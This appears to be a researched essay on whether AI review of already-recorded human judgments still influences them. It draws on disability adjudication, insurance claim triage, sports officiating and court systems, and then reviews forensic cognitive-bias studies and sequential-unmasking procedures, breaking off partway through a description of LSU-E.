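# Whether AI review of completed human judgments still shapes those judgments

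## What it would mean for a later review to have no effect

Post-hoc AI review uses an artificial intelligence system to check a judgment that a person has already made and recorded. Benefits agencies, insurers, sports leagues and scientific conferences have all tried some form of it. The organisations that run these checks often point out that people still make every decision, which makes it easy to believe that the checks don't affect human judgment. A rule in the European Union's AI Act is partly based on that belief. Whether it is true depends not only on who decides, but also on factors such as who sees the AI's output and whether the decision-maker knew that a check was coming.

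The US Social Security Administration (SSA) runs a check of this kind on disability benefits. An administrative law judge hears a claim and issues a written decision. If the claimant appeals, or the decision is selected for a quality sample, an analyst in the agency's appeals office examines it and can run the text through a program named Insight, which tests for roughly 30 kinds of possible error. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes one test that compares an age-related regulation cited in the decision with the claimant's date of birth on file. If the two conflict, a flag appears on the analyst's screen, and nothing further happens automatically. The analyst may consider the flag trivial, or may recommend that an appeals adjudicator send the case back. *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software* (2019), an audit by the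 SSA Office of the Inspector General, reports that appeals analysts did not have to use the program at the time.

People might reasonably expect such a flag to leave the judge's decision alone, because the judge signed before the program ran, a cause cannot come after its effect, and everyone who sees the flag is free to disregard it. A late check also has an advantage over early advice. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) reports from fieldwork that Shanghai prosecutors who see an AI sentencing recommendation first find it very hard to depart from. Putting the human judgment first removes that particular influence. Forensic science applies the same idea in sequential unmasking, where an examiner analyses and records the evidence before learning other facts of the case.

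But the order of events only keeps the review's output from influencing the judgment that came before it. A judge who knows that software will check the decision may write it differently from the start. An appeals office can reopen a signed decision. A flag on one decision could also influence how the judge decides later claims. SSA's appeals office uses data from its quality reviews to improve training and clarify policy, which is one possible way for a flag to affect later hearings.

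People may still act on a flag that they are free to ignore. SSA studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all appeals analysts could use Insight, and found that they used it 55 to 60 percent of the time. Users recorded 0.9 errors per case and non-users 0.7. Because analysts chose whether to use it, some or all of that gap may reflect differences in the analysts who liked the program or the cases they tried it on. These figures don't establish whether Insight had any effect, but they make it unsafe to assume it had none.

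### Timing, authority and visibility

A completed judgment is a conclusion that a person has recorded before seeing AI output on the same case. The record matters because an unrecorded conclusion can drift towards the AI's answer without leaving a trace. An appeals analyst who runs Insight on an issued decision is doing post-hoc review in this sense. Decision writers in SSA's hearing offices run the same software on drafts before the judge signs, so the output helps shape the document.

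Chinese courts are a harder case. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, describes alerts that go off when a draft judgment diverges from earlier rulings. The draft looks like a completed judgment, but the judge has already had to search through "similar cases" that an algorithm selected, so AI output on the case came before the draft.

Reviews of completed judgments differ in timing, authority and visibility, and people often confuse these. Timing is when the review's output arrives. Whether anyone can still change the record at that point matters as much as whether the person has already recorded a conclusion. A flag that arrives an hour after a judge signs, while the appeal period is open, could still lead to a change in the ruling, unlike one that arrives after the case can no longer be reopened.

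A review's authority is the power its output has over the decision. The person can ignore the output of an advisory review, but the output of a binding review replaces the human decision when the two differ. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) describes a binding review that professional tennis has used since 2006. A player challenges a line call, and if the camera system Hawk-Eye contradicts the umpire, the umpire's call is overturned. Some advisory reviews still make disagreeing harder. The judges in Luo's account can depart from earlier rulings, but they must first justify the departure to the leadership of their court.

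Visibility means who sees the output. Hawk-Eye's verdict appears on a large screen for the players and the crowd. Insight's flags on an issued decision go to an appeals analyst. The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* (2019) described a warning system, then under development in some courts, that would alert a judge's superiors when a judgment differed greatly from those in similar cases. Timing and authority alone would not distinguish that warning from a private note to the judge, but the judge has much more reason to worry about a warning to a superior.

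### The same case with and without the review

A review is causally inert if judgments, records and outcomes are the same as they would have been without it. The comparison is between two versions of one situation, with the same judge and the same case, where the review exists in one version and not in the other. Write r = 1 for the version with the review and r = 0 for the version without. Four things can then differ:

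- J(r), the first judgment, which the person records before seeing any AI output on the case
- F(r), the final recorded judgment
- O(r), the outcome for the person whom the decision concerns
- L(r), the judgments that the same decision-maker reaches in later cases

The review has no effect if and only if J(1) = J(0), F(1) = F(0), O(1) = O(0) and L(1) = L(0) for every case.

The four need separate letters because one can change while another does not. Suppose a tennis umpire calls a ball out exactly as they would have done before Hawk-Eye. If a player challenges the call and wins, O has changed but J has not. Something earlier in the process can also change without affecting the outcome. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which humans and an AI system supervised each other's critiques of a conference submission. Four people who worked from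 an AI-written critique rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, where the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8, and the AI flagged several of the human critiques. The area chair, who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, still recommended rejection, as in the original process. We can infer little from this about the next paper, which might be closer to the threshold for acceptance.

Nobody can observe the same case both with and without later review, so researchers have to compare groups of cases. A group average can barely change even when individual judgments change in opposite directions. In tennis, Almog and colleagues estimate that umpires' mistakes on balls that landed within 100 mm of the line fell by about 8 percent after Hawk-Eye review began, a change that is not statistically significant once they control for features of the point and match. On balls that landed out by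 less than 20 mm, mistakes rose by 34 percent. Someone who saw only the overall rate could easily have concluded that review had almost no effect.

### Five routes of influence

An anticipation effect is a change in the first judgment that occurs because the person knows a review may follow. After Hawk-Eye review was introduced in tennis, the share of balls within 20 mm of the line that umpires called in rose from 42.8 to 49 percent. Umpires had a reason to favor "in" under the rules, because a wrong "out" call stops play and no review can restart the rally where it stood, whereas a wrong "in" call is easier to repair. An umpire who leans towards "in" for this reason has changed the judgment before any player challenges it. The tennis data cannot isolate anticipation completely, because the shift took over a year to appear in full and umpires were being overruled in the meantime.

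Experiments on AI advice suggest the same, though they test a slightly different situation. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who had no AI to consult suspended judgment at a rate of 0.36, and having the option to ask an AI nearly eliminated such answers. Participants with that option could get help before answering, whereas a person facing a later review cannot. In both situations, though, behaviour changes before the AI has given any output.

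The most obvious way for a later review to affect a completed judgment is a revision effect, a change the person makes to the judgment after seeing the review's output. In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), people who had written reviews of scientific papers received AI comments on them, and on average they agreed that they had considered revising. More experienced reviewers were less likely to actually edit their reviews, so the same advisory review may lead one reviewer to revise and have almost no effect on another.

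A carry-over effect occurs when the output of earlier reviews changes a person's judgments on later cases. Major League Baseball introduced a challenge system for ball and strike calls in 2026. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, compared umpires' behavior after the system overturned a call with their behavior after it upheld one. After an overturned call, umpires temporarily adjusted their later calls near the edge of the strike zone where the correction had fallen, but the adjustment did not consistently last into the next game. These later pitches had not yet been reviewed when umpires called them, so a study of only the challenged calls would have missed the change.

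Selection is easier to overlook because a human can still make every individual decision. New Zealand's public injury insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), pays weekly compensation to people whose injuries keep them from working. Bradley (2026), in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*, reports on a tool that ACC began to trial in October 2025 and rolled out in June 2026. A language model reads medical notes, letters, imaging and transcripts of check-in calls on claims that ACC is already paying, and picks out those that may no longer qualify. In the trial it sorted claims into "suspend", "client on track" and "cannot assess". A "suspend" label did not itself stop payments, but a case manager had to treat the claim as high priority and review it within 72 hours.

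ACC maintains that the tool makes neither decisions nor recommendations. Even if that is true, the review has a considerable effect. When staff reviewed claims manually, clinical advisers recommended suspension in about 15 percent of them. With the tool, they recommended it in 23.5 percent, or about 85 more recommendations per 1,000 reviews. The advisers may have judged every claim just as they would have without the tool, and the difference could come entirely from which claims reached them.

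It could also come partly from how staff referred the claims. ACC instructed staff to ask the adviser why the incapacity was not related to the covered injury, a wording that favours one answer. The trial figures do not separate the effect of the question from that of the choice of claims.

ACC later defended its tool by saying that about half of some 2,100 flagged claims ended with no change, as Walton (2026) reports in *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions*. Some claimants in the other half received more support, but the deputy chief executive who gave the figures could not say how many had gained and how many had lost their payments. For the people whose claims changed, a manual review of the same claim may be the wrong comparison, because without the tool perhaps nobody would have opened the file that month. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing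 a model that picks claims for review in Universal Credit, a large welfare benefit, and also says that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

The remaining route is appraisal, in which an organisation uses the output to assess its staff. The Chinese warning system of 2019 would have prompted superiors to start a supervision procedure against the judge. Such a procedure might leave the sentence unchanged but still teach the judge that an unusual sentence can lead to supervision. Appraisal then strengthens anticipation. It can also affect later judgments without changing anyone's behaviour, because an organisation that promotes or removes people based on AI output changes who decides later cases. Anticipation does not require appraisal, however. Tennis authorities kept Hawk-Eye data out of umpires' evaluations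 for the first couple of years, and the umpires' calls still shifted.

### When a review would be inert

Each route suggests a condition that would close it:

- The person does not know that a review may follow, or knows and judges no differently.
- Nobody who can change the record sees the output while a change is still possible.
- The output never reaches the person afterwards, either directly or through training, guidance or a colleague's remark.
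- Nobody uses the output to decide which cases to look at again, or in what order.
- Nobody uses it to appraise, promote, reassign or discipline staff.

Running the review must also not delay cases or take staff away from them. If all these conditions hold, the review cannot affect a judgment, a record or an outcome. A review can still turn out to have no effect when some conditions fail, for instance because everyone who sees the flags disregards them. But that would depend on those particular people at that time, so someone would have to measure it, and a new manager or a newspaper story could change it.

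Organisations can meet several of the conditions at once by running a review in shadow mode, logging its output without showing it to the people under review. Shadow mode blocks both revision by those people and direct carry-over. It does not by itself block selection or appraisal, because other people may still use the output.

SSA's appeals office, for example, built a model to estimate how likely pending claims were to succeed, and kept the estimates from adjudicators so as not to prejudice them. It then generally had staff work the likelier claims first. Even if adjudicators had reached the same decision in every case, the model would still have affected claimants by moving some forward and others back. The model assessed undecided cases, but a post-hoc review could affect claimants in the same way. Delay is serious in this system. Glaze and colleagues note that between 2008 and 2019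 most claimants waited over a year for an appeal, and that nearly 110,000 applicants died before receiving a final decision.

Tennis had a period that came close to shadow mode. Before players could challenge calls, some tournaments used Hawk-Eye only for broadcasts and data recording, and its readings did not change any calls. But television commentators could see the replays and tell a large audience that the umpire had been wrong, so umpires had some reason to fear embarrassment even though they would not be overruled. For this reason, Almog and colleagues think their before-and-after comparison probably understates the effect of AI oversight.

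So a later review comes closest to having no effect when it runs in shadow mode and nobody uses its output while the cases and careers in question are still open. Even then, anticipating the review may influence staff, and this effect is the hardest to prevent. Staff who learn that software is logging its disagreements with them may wonder who will read the log. Glaze and colleagues, writing about the logging of staff activity in general, suggest that managers could promise not to use the data for performance evaluations, which helps to the extent that staff believe the promise. Secrecy would prevent this effect more reliably, but covert monitoring of employees raises ethical and possibly legal problems.

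An inert review corrects no errors, but it is useful as a measurement. The log records what the AI would have flagged while people worked as they normally do, and an organisation can compare that record with what happens once the flags become visible. The review is no longer inert once managers act on the log.

An effect may well be an improvement. In the SSA study, adjudicators returned 12.6 percent of Insight users' cases to the analysts because of quality problems, against 21.5 percent for non-users. Analysts chose whether to use the program, so the caution about the error counts applies here too, but if even part of the gap is due to Insight, the review had a good effect. Researchers need to compare judgments made with and without review to learn whether it changes them, and they also need a standard for the right judgment to learn whether the change is an improvement. Disability claims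 usually lack a standard as exact as the one in tennis, which is accurate to a few millimetres.

The absence of an effect matters most where human judgment has to serve as an independent check on AI. If an AI system and a human checker each miss one faulty case in ten, and their misses are unrelated, about one faulty case in a hundred will get past both. If the checker has come to see cases just as the AI does, they will miss the same ones, and one in ten will get past both. Earlier reviews could produce that result by influencing the checker's later judgments, without altering any completed ones. Agreement between the human and the AI would also rise, and managers could easily mistake this for evidence that the AI was accurate.

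In baseball, umpires' effective strike zone moved towards the automated one in 2026 by more than the trend of earlier seasons would predict. The league can welcome this because the automated zone is now the standard for challenged calls. But a benefits agency that relies on its judges to catch the software's mistakes would have reason to worry if their decisions moved towards the software's in the same way.

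## How case information changes forensic examiners' judgments

Courts rely on forensic examiners to reach conclusions from the physical evidence alone, and for about twenty years researchers have tested whether they do. An examiner typically compares two things, such as a mark from a crime scene and a suspect's fingerprint, and decides whether they came from the same source. The experiments vary what else the examiner knows: whether a suspect confessed, whether a colleague has already found a match, or which print a computer ranked highest. Only the last involves a machine, but all test whether an expert's judgment changes when the expert knows someone else's conclusion.

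### How a comparison works and where information gets in

A fingerprint examination has four steps: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. In analysis, the examiner looks at the crime-scene print alone, marks its features and decides whether it is clear enough to use. Most of the features are minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. In comparison, the examiner puts the print beside one from a known person and looks for features that agree or conflict. In evaluation, the examiner reaches a conclusion of identification (same source), exclusion (different sources) or inconclusive. In verification, a second examiner repeats the earlier steps, as *Resolving latent conflict* describes.

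The known print may belong to a suspect the police have named or come from a computer search. An Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) turns the marked features into a kind of map, searches a database for similar maps and returns a ranked list of candidates. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, note that an examiner usually compares the top 10 to 20 by eye before deciding whether any of them match.

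DNA analysis can also require judgment. An instrument produces a chart whose peaks show which genetic variants are present at fixed positions in the genome, and the analyst compares these with a suspect's profile. Ample DNA from one person leaves little to interpret, but when a sample is small, degraded or mixed, the analyst may have to decide whether a low peak is a real variant or noise. *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, a review by Curley, Munro and colleagues, describes two exercises in which 69 and then 108 laboratories interpreted the same mixtures. The laboratories' interpretations varied considerably, especially for people who had contributed little of the DNA.

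Outside information can reach the examiner at any of these steps. In some police forces the person who searches the crime scene also examines the marks, and so already knows what the detectives suspect. Gibb and Riemen give examples of what a first examiner might tell a verifier when handing over a case, such as that the identification is easy or that the investigating officer needs a name quickly.

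*The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects* (Dror, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways case information spreads. In a bias cascade, irrelevant information passes from one stage to a later one, for example from the crime scene to the laboratory. In a bias snowball, separate lines of evidence influence one another and the distortion grows. An examiner who knows that DNA from a bite matched the suspect may judge the bite mark to be a closer match, and an eyewitness who hears about both may become more certain.

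Whether information is irrelevant depends on the question the examiner has to answer. A fingerprint examiner needs to know what surface a mark came from and which chemical or powder made it visible, because both affect how the ridges look. A detective or a jury might properly care about the suspect's criminal record and alibi, but these are task-irrelevant for the examiner because they have no bearing on whether two ridge patterns agree.

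### Experts who judged the same evidence differently

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American. Several experts confirmed the match. Part of the error came from working backwards from Mayfield's print. The first examiner reinterpreted five of the seven points originally marked on the crime-scene print so that they fitted Mayfield's better (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014, *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*). According to Wang's *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Science*, the Justice Department's inspector general named confirmation bias as a contributing factor.

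Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years of experience. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year without being told when. A colleague gave each expert a pair of prints that the same expert had judged to be a match in a real investigation about five years earlier, but said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts could take as long as they liked, and were told to ignore the background and look only at the prints.

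Only one of the five examiners again called their pair a match. Three called theirs a definite non-match, and one found too little information to decide. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing of the study, had confirmed all five pairs as matches.

Examiners also change their minds without prompting, and the study had no control group to show how often these five would have done so. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who saw the same fingerprint evidence twice reached a different conclusion about 10 percent of the time. If each of the five independently had a 10 percent chance of changing their conclusion, four or more would do so about once in 2,000 tries. The true rate could be higher for these prints or after a gap of five years, but it would have to be far higher to explain the result.

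So the context probably did change some judgments, though a sample of five people is too small to show how often this happens in ordinary work. The story was also unusually strong, because the FBI's error was public knowledge and anyone who believed the story had good reason to expect a non-match. Despite the paper's title, the experiment led examiners to reject correct identifications, not to make false ones.

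Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, tested the effect of context by removing it from a real case. One man had admitted to taking part in a gang rape and testified against others in return for a lighter sentence. State law required corroboration of such testimony, so the prosecution depended heavily on the DNA. The original analysts concluded that one suspect could not be excluded as a contributor to the mixture. Dror and Hampikian gave the same charts and technical details, without the context of the case, to 17 analysts at an accredited government laboratory. Twelve excluded the suspect, four found the evidence inconclusive and one agreed with the original conclusion.

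The 17 analysts disagreed even though they worked in the same laboratory under the same guidelines, which is good evidence that interpreting this mixture was subjective. The evidence of bias is weaker. Only two analysts had the case information (BlueSci, 2012), and analysts were not randomly assigned to the two groups. If the original two discussed the case or one checked the other's work, their agreement is closer to one opinion than two. One of the 17 reached the same conclusion without the case information, so it could have been an unusual reading unrelated to the plea bargain. Dror and Hampikian write only that the context "appears to have influenced" the interpretation.

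### Markings that changed once the second print appeared

Ulery and colleagues studied something closer to a completed judgment, because their software made examiners record an analysis of the crime-scene print before they could see the known print. Each of 170 working examiners received 22 pairs of prints. In 17 pairs both prints came from the same finger, and in the other five they did not. Examiners first marked the crime-scene print and rated its usefulness. They could still change their markings once the known print appeared beside it, but the software kept both versions.

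Every examiner changed some of them. In 90.3 percent of identifications, the examiner added or deleted minutiae after seeing the known print. Changes were much rarer when the prints came from different people:

| What the examiner concluded | Comparisons with minutiae added or deleted, same source | Comparisons with minutiae added or deleted, different sources |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 55.8% | 23.3% |
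| Exclusion | 40.8% | 28.1% |

The examiners didn't know which pairs matched, and in these rows they had not concluded that the prints matched. The matching print still seems to have drawn their attention to particular places. Looking at the same image again might have produced some of the changes, and the study had no group that re-marked the print without a comparison. But a second look alone would not explain why the changes depended on which print was shown beside the image.

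Many of the changes were probably harmless or useful. An examiner may have noticed a feature during analysis but thought it too unclear to mark, or known that a ridge ended somewhere in a blurred area and later placed the point more exactly. Some agencies teach examiners to mark only a few features at first. A panel that reviewed a sample of the responses found most of the changes reasonable, though it also saw occasional features that nobody could have detected without the second print. After the revisions, different examiners' markings agreed somewhat more. That could mean the markings had become more accurate, or that the same print had influenced all the examiners.

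The changes mattered most when few minutiae corresponded. In 93 of the 140 identifications that rested on eight or fewer corresponding minutiae, examiners had added at least one of those minutiae after seeing the known print. When the known print did match, examiners also identified 26 percent of the crime-scene prints they had earlier rated as useful only for excluding people. The figure was 1.8 percent in an earlier test by the same research group, which did not require detailed marking. Marking each correspondence may have encouraged examiners to reach a firmer conclusion.

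One examiner made the study's only false identification. That examiner kept none of the original minutiae in place, deleted 16, added 13 and moved one, and rated the comparison as easy. Of the ten other examiners who received the same pair, eight excluded it and two called it inconclusive. Heavy re-marking is not a reliable sign of error, because this examiner kept none of the original minutiae in 16 of 22 comparisons, and other examiners sometimes made extensive changes before reaching correct identifications.

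Some evidence suggests that recording an analysis first changes how a comparison print affects examiners' judgments. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found that examiners were more likely to call a crime-scene print suitable when a non-matching print was already beside it than when they saw it alone. In the study by Ulery and colleagues, examiners first rated the print alone, and those who changed their rating after seeing a non-matching print lowered it more often than they raised it. The two studies differ in other ways, so the order of the steps is only one possible explanation for the different results.

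### Verifiers who knew the first conclusion

A verifier often knows what the first examiner decided and may simply agree. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, tested for this with 43 fingerprint specialists, who each judged six pairs of prints. Fifteen received no context. Twelve received a worksheet of conclusions attributed to a competent examiner. The other 16 were led to believe that the conclusions came from an internationally known expert's real case, and also received an official-looking report.

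The specialists who saw earlier conclusions gave significantly fewer definite answers and significantly fewer wrong answers than the control group. Seeing those conclusions made them more cautious rather than more likely to agree. In contrast, medical students who took a similar test tended to make mistakes when the worksheet suggested a wrong answer.

This is probably the best evidence against the idea that context always makes experts worse, but it does not show that telling verifiers the first conclusion is a good policy. A verifier who answers "inconclusive" avoids an error but neither confirms a correct identification nor firmly rejects a false one. The setting may also have encouraged caution, since someone asked to check a famous expert's case may suspect a trap. A junior examiner who verifies a senior colleague's work every week faces different pressures, and Gibb and Riemen ask whether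 such a person would dare to disagree.

Curley and colleagues describe research by Kerstholt and colleagues that compared first and second examiners' conclusions about bullets in actual cases. The researchers expected more bias from the first examiners, who knew more about the case, but the second examiners were more likely to conclude that the suspect's gun had fired the bullets.

### The order of a computer's search list

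The closest forensic parallel to AI output is the ranked list from a fingerprint search. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested whether the ranking affects the examiner who works through it (the experiment was also published as a journal article in 2012). They slipped 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each into the normal casework of 23 examiners, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. In the lists that contained the true match, they moved it to the very top, near the top, near the bottom or the very bottom.

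The correct print's position in the computer's list affected how often examiners missed it, either by wrongly excluding it or by calling the comparison inconclusive. False identifications were more likely near the top of the list, and examiners made them even when the correct print was further down. Position had a stronger effect when examiners spent less time on a comparison. The computer's match scores made no difference.

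The design avoids several weaknesses of the earlier studies because it had far more comparisons, the researchers controlled the order, and the examiners believed they were doing ordinary work. There were only 23 examiners, so we should still be careful about generalising to the profession. Normally, most true matches that a search finds do appear first, so the examiners were using limited time sensibly when they gave the first candidate more attention.

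It is less sensible to accept weaker evidence for a match because the candidate is ranked first. The computer ranks prints by similarity, which the examiner is supposed to judge independently, so an examiner swayed by the ranking counts the similarity twice. The danger grows with the size of the database, because a larger one is more likely to contain a stranger's very similar print. That print will tend to rank near the top, where examiners in this experiment were most likely to make a false identification.

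The order of a ranked list changed how examiners judged individual prints, even though the list did not state that any candidate was a match. So a system that sorts cases, such as the claims tool at New Zealand's injury insurer, may affect how people judge each case as well as which cases they see.

### How strong the evidence is as a whole

Cooper and Meterko's *Cognitive bias research in forensic science*, a 2019 systematic review, covers 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. Eleven concerned fingerprints, and no other discipline had more than three. Seventeen studies tested only practising examiners, two tested trainees, three mixed examiners with students, and the rest mostly tested students or members of the public. Information about the suspect or the crime affected conclusions in 9 of the 11 studies that examined it. The way examiners used comparison samples also affected conclusions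 in 4 of 4 studies, as did knowledge of an earlier decision in 4 of 4.

The effect is probably not limited to fingerprints, given the range of tasks. People reached different conclusions in handwriting comparisons when they knew of a confession. The reviewers' summary for CSAFE, a US centre for forensic statistics, mentions a study of whether the clothes found with a skeleton could affect an anthropologist's conclusion about the skeleton's sex.

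Nine out of eleven is the share of studies that found an effect of any size, not the chance that context will change a given judgment. Small studies that find nothing may also be less likely to be published. Cooper and Meterko criticised the research they reviewed: many samples were too small, some statistical tests were unsuitable for the data, and none of the studies explained how it had randomised participants. Kerstholt and colleagues, however, found no effect of context in either of two experiments, one on bullets and one on shoe prints.

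Curley and colleagues go further and argue that a biased judgment need not be a less accurate one. They rely partly on an experiment by Searston, Tangen and Eva, in which people were readier to call two fingerprints a match when the crime was serious, but were no less accurate overall. Psychologists would describe this as a change in criterion, the threshold at which a person says yes, with no change in sensitivity, the ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. If H is the proportion of matching pairs that someone calls a match, F is the proportion of non-matching pairs that they call a match, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

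- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Case information can do harm even when it doesn't make examiners less accurate. An imaginary examiner who calls 80 of 100 matching pairs a match, along with 5 of 100 non-matching pairs, has a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 0.4. If knowing that the crime is serious lowers c to zero and d′ stays the same, the examiner will call about 89 of the matching pairs and 11 of the non-matching pairs a match. Correct judgments rise slightly, from 175 to about 178 out of 200, but false identifications more than double, and in a criminal case those are usually the errors we most want to avoid.

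### Whether examiners should use context

Some forensic scientists object that withholding context is misguided, because context often points to the truth. Police don't pick suspects at random, so in real casework more pairs probably match than not. If 900 of every 1,000 pairs matched, the imaginary examiner's lower threshold would raise the number of correct answers from 815 to about 893. Whitman and Koppl, whom Curley and colleagues cite, argue that an examiner who combines the physical evidence with prior beliefs about guilt may be behaving rationally, roughly in line with Bayesian statistics.

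William Thompson's reply to this kind of argument is known as the criminalist's paradox. He argues that an examiner can become more accurate by using case information and still make the court less accurate. Suppose a confession is 10 times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if the suspect is innocent, and an independent fingerprint match is 100 times as likely. A jury that treats the two as separate evidence should multiply its odds of guilt by 1,000. Now suppose the examiner reports a match whenever there has been a confession. The report then adds nothing, and the jury should multiply the odds by only 10. The jury usually can't know this, so it counts the confession twice.

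Something similar may have happened to Josiah Sutton, who was wrongly convicted of rape in the United States. According to Curley and colleagues, the victim's identification of Sutton influenced the reading of a DNA mixture, and the DNA result may then have influenced the victim's testimony. The jury heard what seemed to be two independent pieces of evidence. I find Thompson's reply convincing when someone else, such as a jury, will combine the evidence later, but less so when the examiner's conclusion is the only decision anyone will make.

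A practical objection to withholding case information is that examiners who know nothing about a case may run useless tests or answer the wrong question, as Rudin and Inman argue. Budowle and colleagues note that context also helps a laboratory choose among a large number of samples. These are good reasons for somebody in the laboratory to know the case, but weaker reasons for the person who interprets the peaks or ridges to know about a confession. Procedures such as sequential unmasking try to separate the two needs. *A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science* (2019) adds that laboratories should weigh the staff and time that safeguards require against the actual risk. That seems right, particularly for clear prints and single-person DNA, where context probably has little effect.

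### What carries over to AI review

In most of these experiments, examiners received the extra information before or while they formed a judgment. AI review comes after the person under review has formed a judgment, so the Madrid experiment, the DNA comparison and the search-list study don't measure how often that person would change it. The results apply more directly to whoever handles the case next, such as an appeals analyst at the US Social Security Administration who sees software flags before forming a view of a judge's decision.

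The re-marking study is closer to a revision effect, since the examiners had already recorded their analysis. It shows that recording an analysis does not stop people from changing their minds, though it lets others see what changed. The 90 percent figure does not predict the effect of AI review, because the examiners had recorded an analysis of one print, not a final conclusion, and the second print was evidence they were required to use. An AI's output is usually another opinion about evidence the person has already seen.

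In the verification experiment, a completed judgment influenced the person who checked it, while the first examiner's conclusion did not change. This is relevant to reviews in which someone has to settle a disagreement between a human and an AI. The AI's answer may also be influenced if the system reads the human's conclusion and reasoning first. Agreement between the two would then be weaker evidence than it appears.

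AI review probably influences judgments in hard cases too, as case information does, because the influence depends on how uncertain the person is and not on where the information comes from. An AI review could have no effect on easy decisions and still affect most of the difficult ones. Asking staff whether the AI influenced them is unlikely to reveal this. Curley and colleagues cite a survey in which forensic experts saw bias more readily in other fields than in their own, and least of all in their own judgments.

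No examiner in these experiments reached a final conclusion and then learned that a machine's result differed from it. The five experts in the Madrid experiment had each recorded a conclusion years before, but they did not know they were looking at their own cases. Someone who learns that software contradicts a decision they signed yesterday will remember making it and may want to defend it. This could make them harder to sway than the forensic examiners were, unless they also expect a manager to ask why they overruled the software.

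## Sequential unmasking and blind checking: the procedures and their evidence

Forensic laboratories have two main ways to stop case information from swaying an examiner. They can withhold it, or they can delay it until the examiner has recorded what the evidence alone shows. Sequential unmasking controls the order in which information arrives, and blind checking hides one examiner's conclusion from the examiner who checks the work. The case for both rests mostly on the bias experiments. Researchers have directly tested only some of the procedures, with mixed results.

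### The 2008 proposal for DNA

Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, were worried that analysts often know a suspect's DNA profile while they interpret an unclear sample from the crime scene. They proposed a fixed order of work:

1. The analyst reads the crime-scene sample alone, and decides which alleles (genetic variants) it contains, how many people contributed to it, and how likely it is that the test missed some of their alleles.
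2. The analyst writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person as a possible contributor.
3. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there anyway, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and updates the written list for the unknown contributor.
4. The laboratory calculates how common people who fit the list are in the relevant populations.
5. Only then does the analyst see the suspects' profiles and check whether they fit.

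Suppose the chart for one position in the genome has two clear peaks and a low third one. An analyst who knows the suspect's profile may read the low peak as real if the suspect has that allele and dismiss it as noise if not, so neither reading excludes the suspect. An analyst who has to decide before seeing the profile can't fit the reading to the suspect.

The fourth step protects the statistic that the court will hear. If one person in 1,000 fits the written list, an innocent suspect has a 1-in-1,000 chance of fitting it by coincidence. But if the analyst would have loosened the list for any suspect the police sent, that chance is higher and might be 1 in 100.

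Someone still has to know the case, because the surface a stain came from can determine how to extract the DNA. Krane and colleagues give that job to a qualified case manager, who decides what to test and how, while the analyst who interprets the result sees no irrelevant information. Rudin and Inman, who have warned that uninformed examiners may run useless tests, both signed the proposal. The signatories admitted that a case manager might leak information by accident and suggested that laboratories build a more formal barrier. They also pointed out that laboratories already interpret the evidence before seeing a suspect's profile whenever they find the suspect by searching a DNA database.

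### Limits on changing the first record

Under the 2008 rules, analysts could freely change their first reading after seeing a suspect's profile, provided they documented the changes. In *Context Management Toolbox*, a letter that several of the original signatories joined, Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) argued that this was too permissive. Documenting a change lets others see that it may have come from bias, but doesn't prevent the bias. A complete ban on changes would also be a mistake, because the suspect's profile sometimes reveals a real oversight in the first reading.

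Their alternative, Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU), applies to any field where examiners compare a trace from a crime scene with a reference sample from a known source. The examiner always works from the trace to the suspect. The letter suggests that laboratories could restrict later changes to the analysis, for example by capping their number, perhaps as a share of the whole analysis, or by allowing additions but no deletions.

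The restriction could also depend on the examiner's initial confidence. Examiners would rate their confidence in each part of the first analysis, for instance green for certain and red for questionable. They could revise doubtful judgments fairly freely, but changing a confident one might require blind review by a colleague, or the laboratory could forbid it altogether. If the first analysis contained many doubtful judgments, several examiners could study the trace independently and agree on a reading before anyone saw the reference sample.

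The re-marking study by Ulery and colleagues suggests how these rules would work. A ban on deletions would have restrained the examiner who made the only false identification, but it would not have limited additions. A cap on changes would have restrained the same examiner, but also others who made many changes and were right. The confidence rule looks the most promising because it targets the changes that are hardest to explain. However, it depends on honest ratings, and an examiner who wanted to stay free to revise could mark everything as doubtful. The letter reports no trial of any of these rules.

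### Rating each piece of information

LSU was designed for side-by-side comparisons, and many forensic experts don't make any. A pathologist who has to explain a death has no reference sample to hide. In 2021 Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version, LSU-E, which covers any forensic decision and also aims to reduce inconsistency between examiners who have no particular bias. It orders information by three properties:

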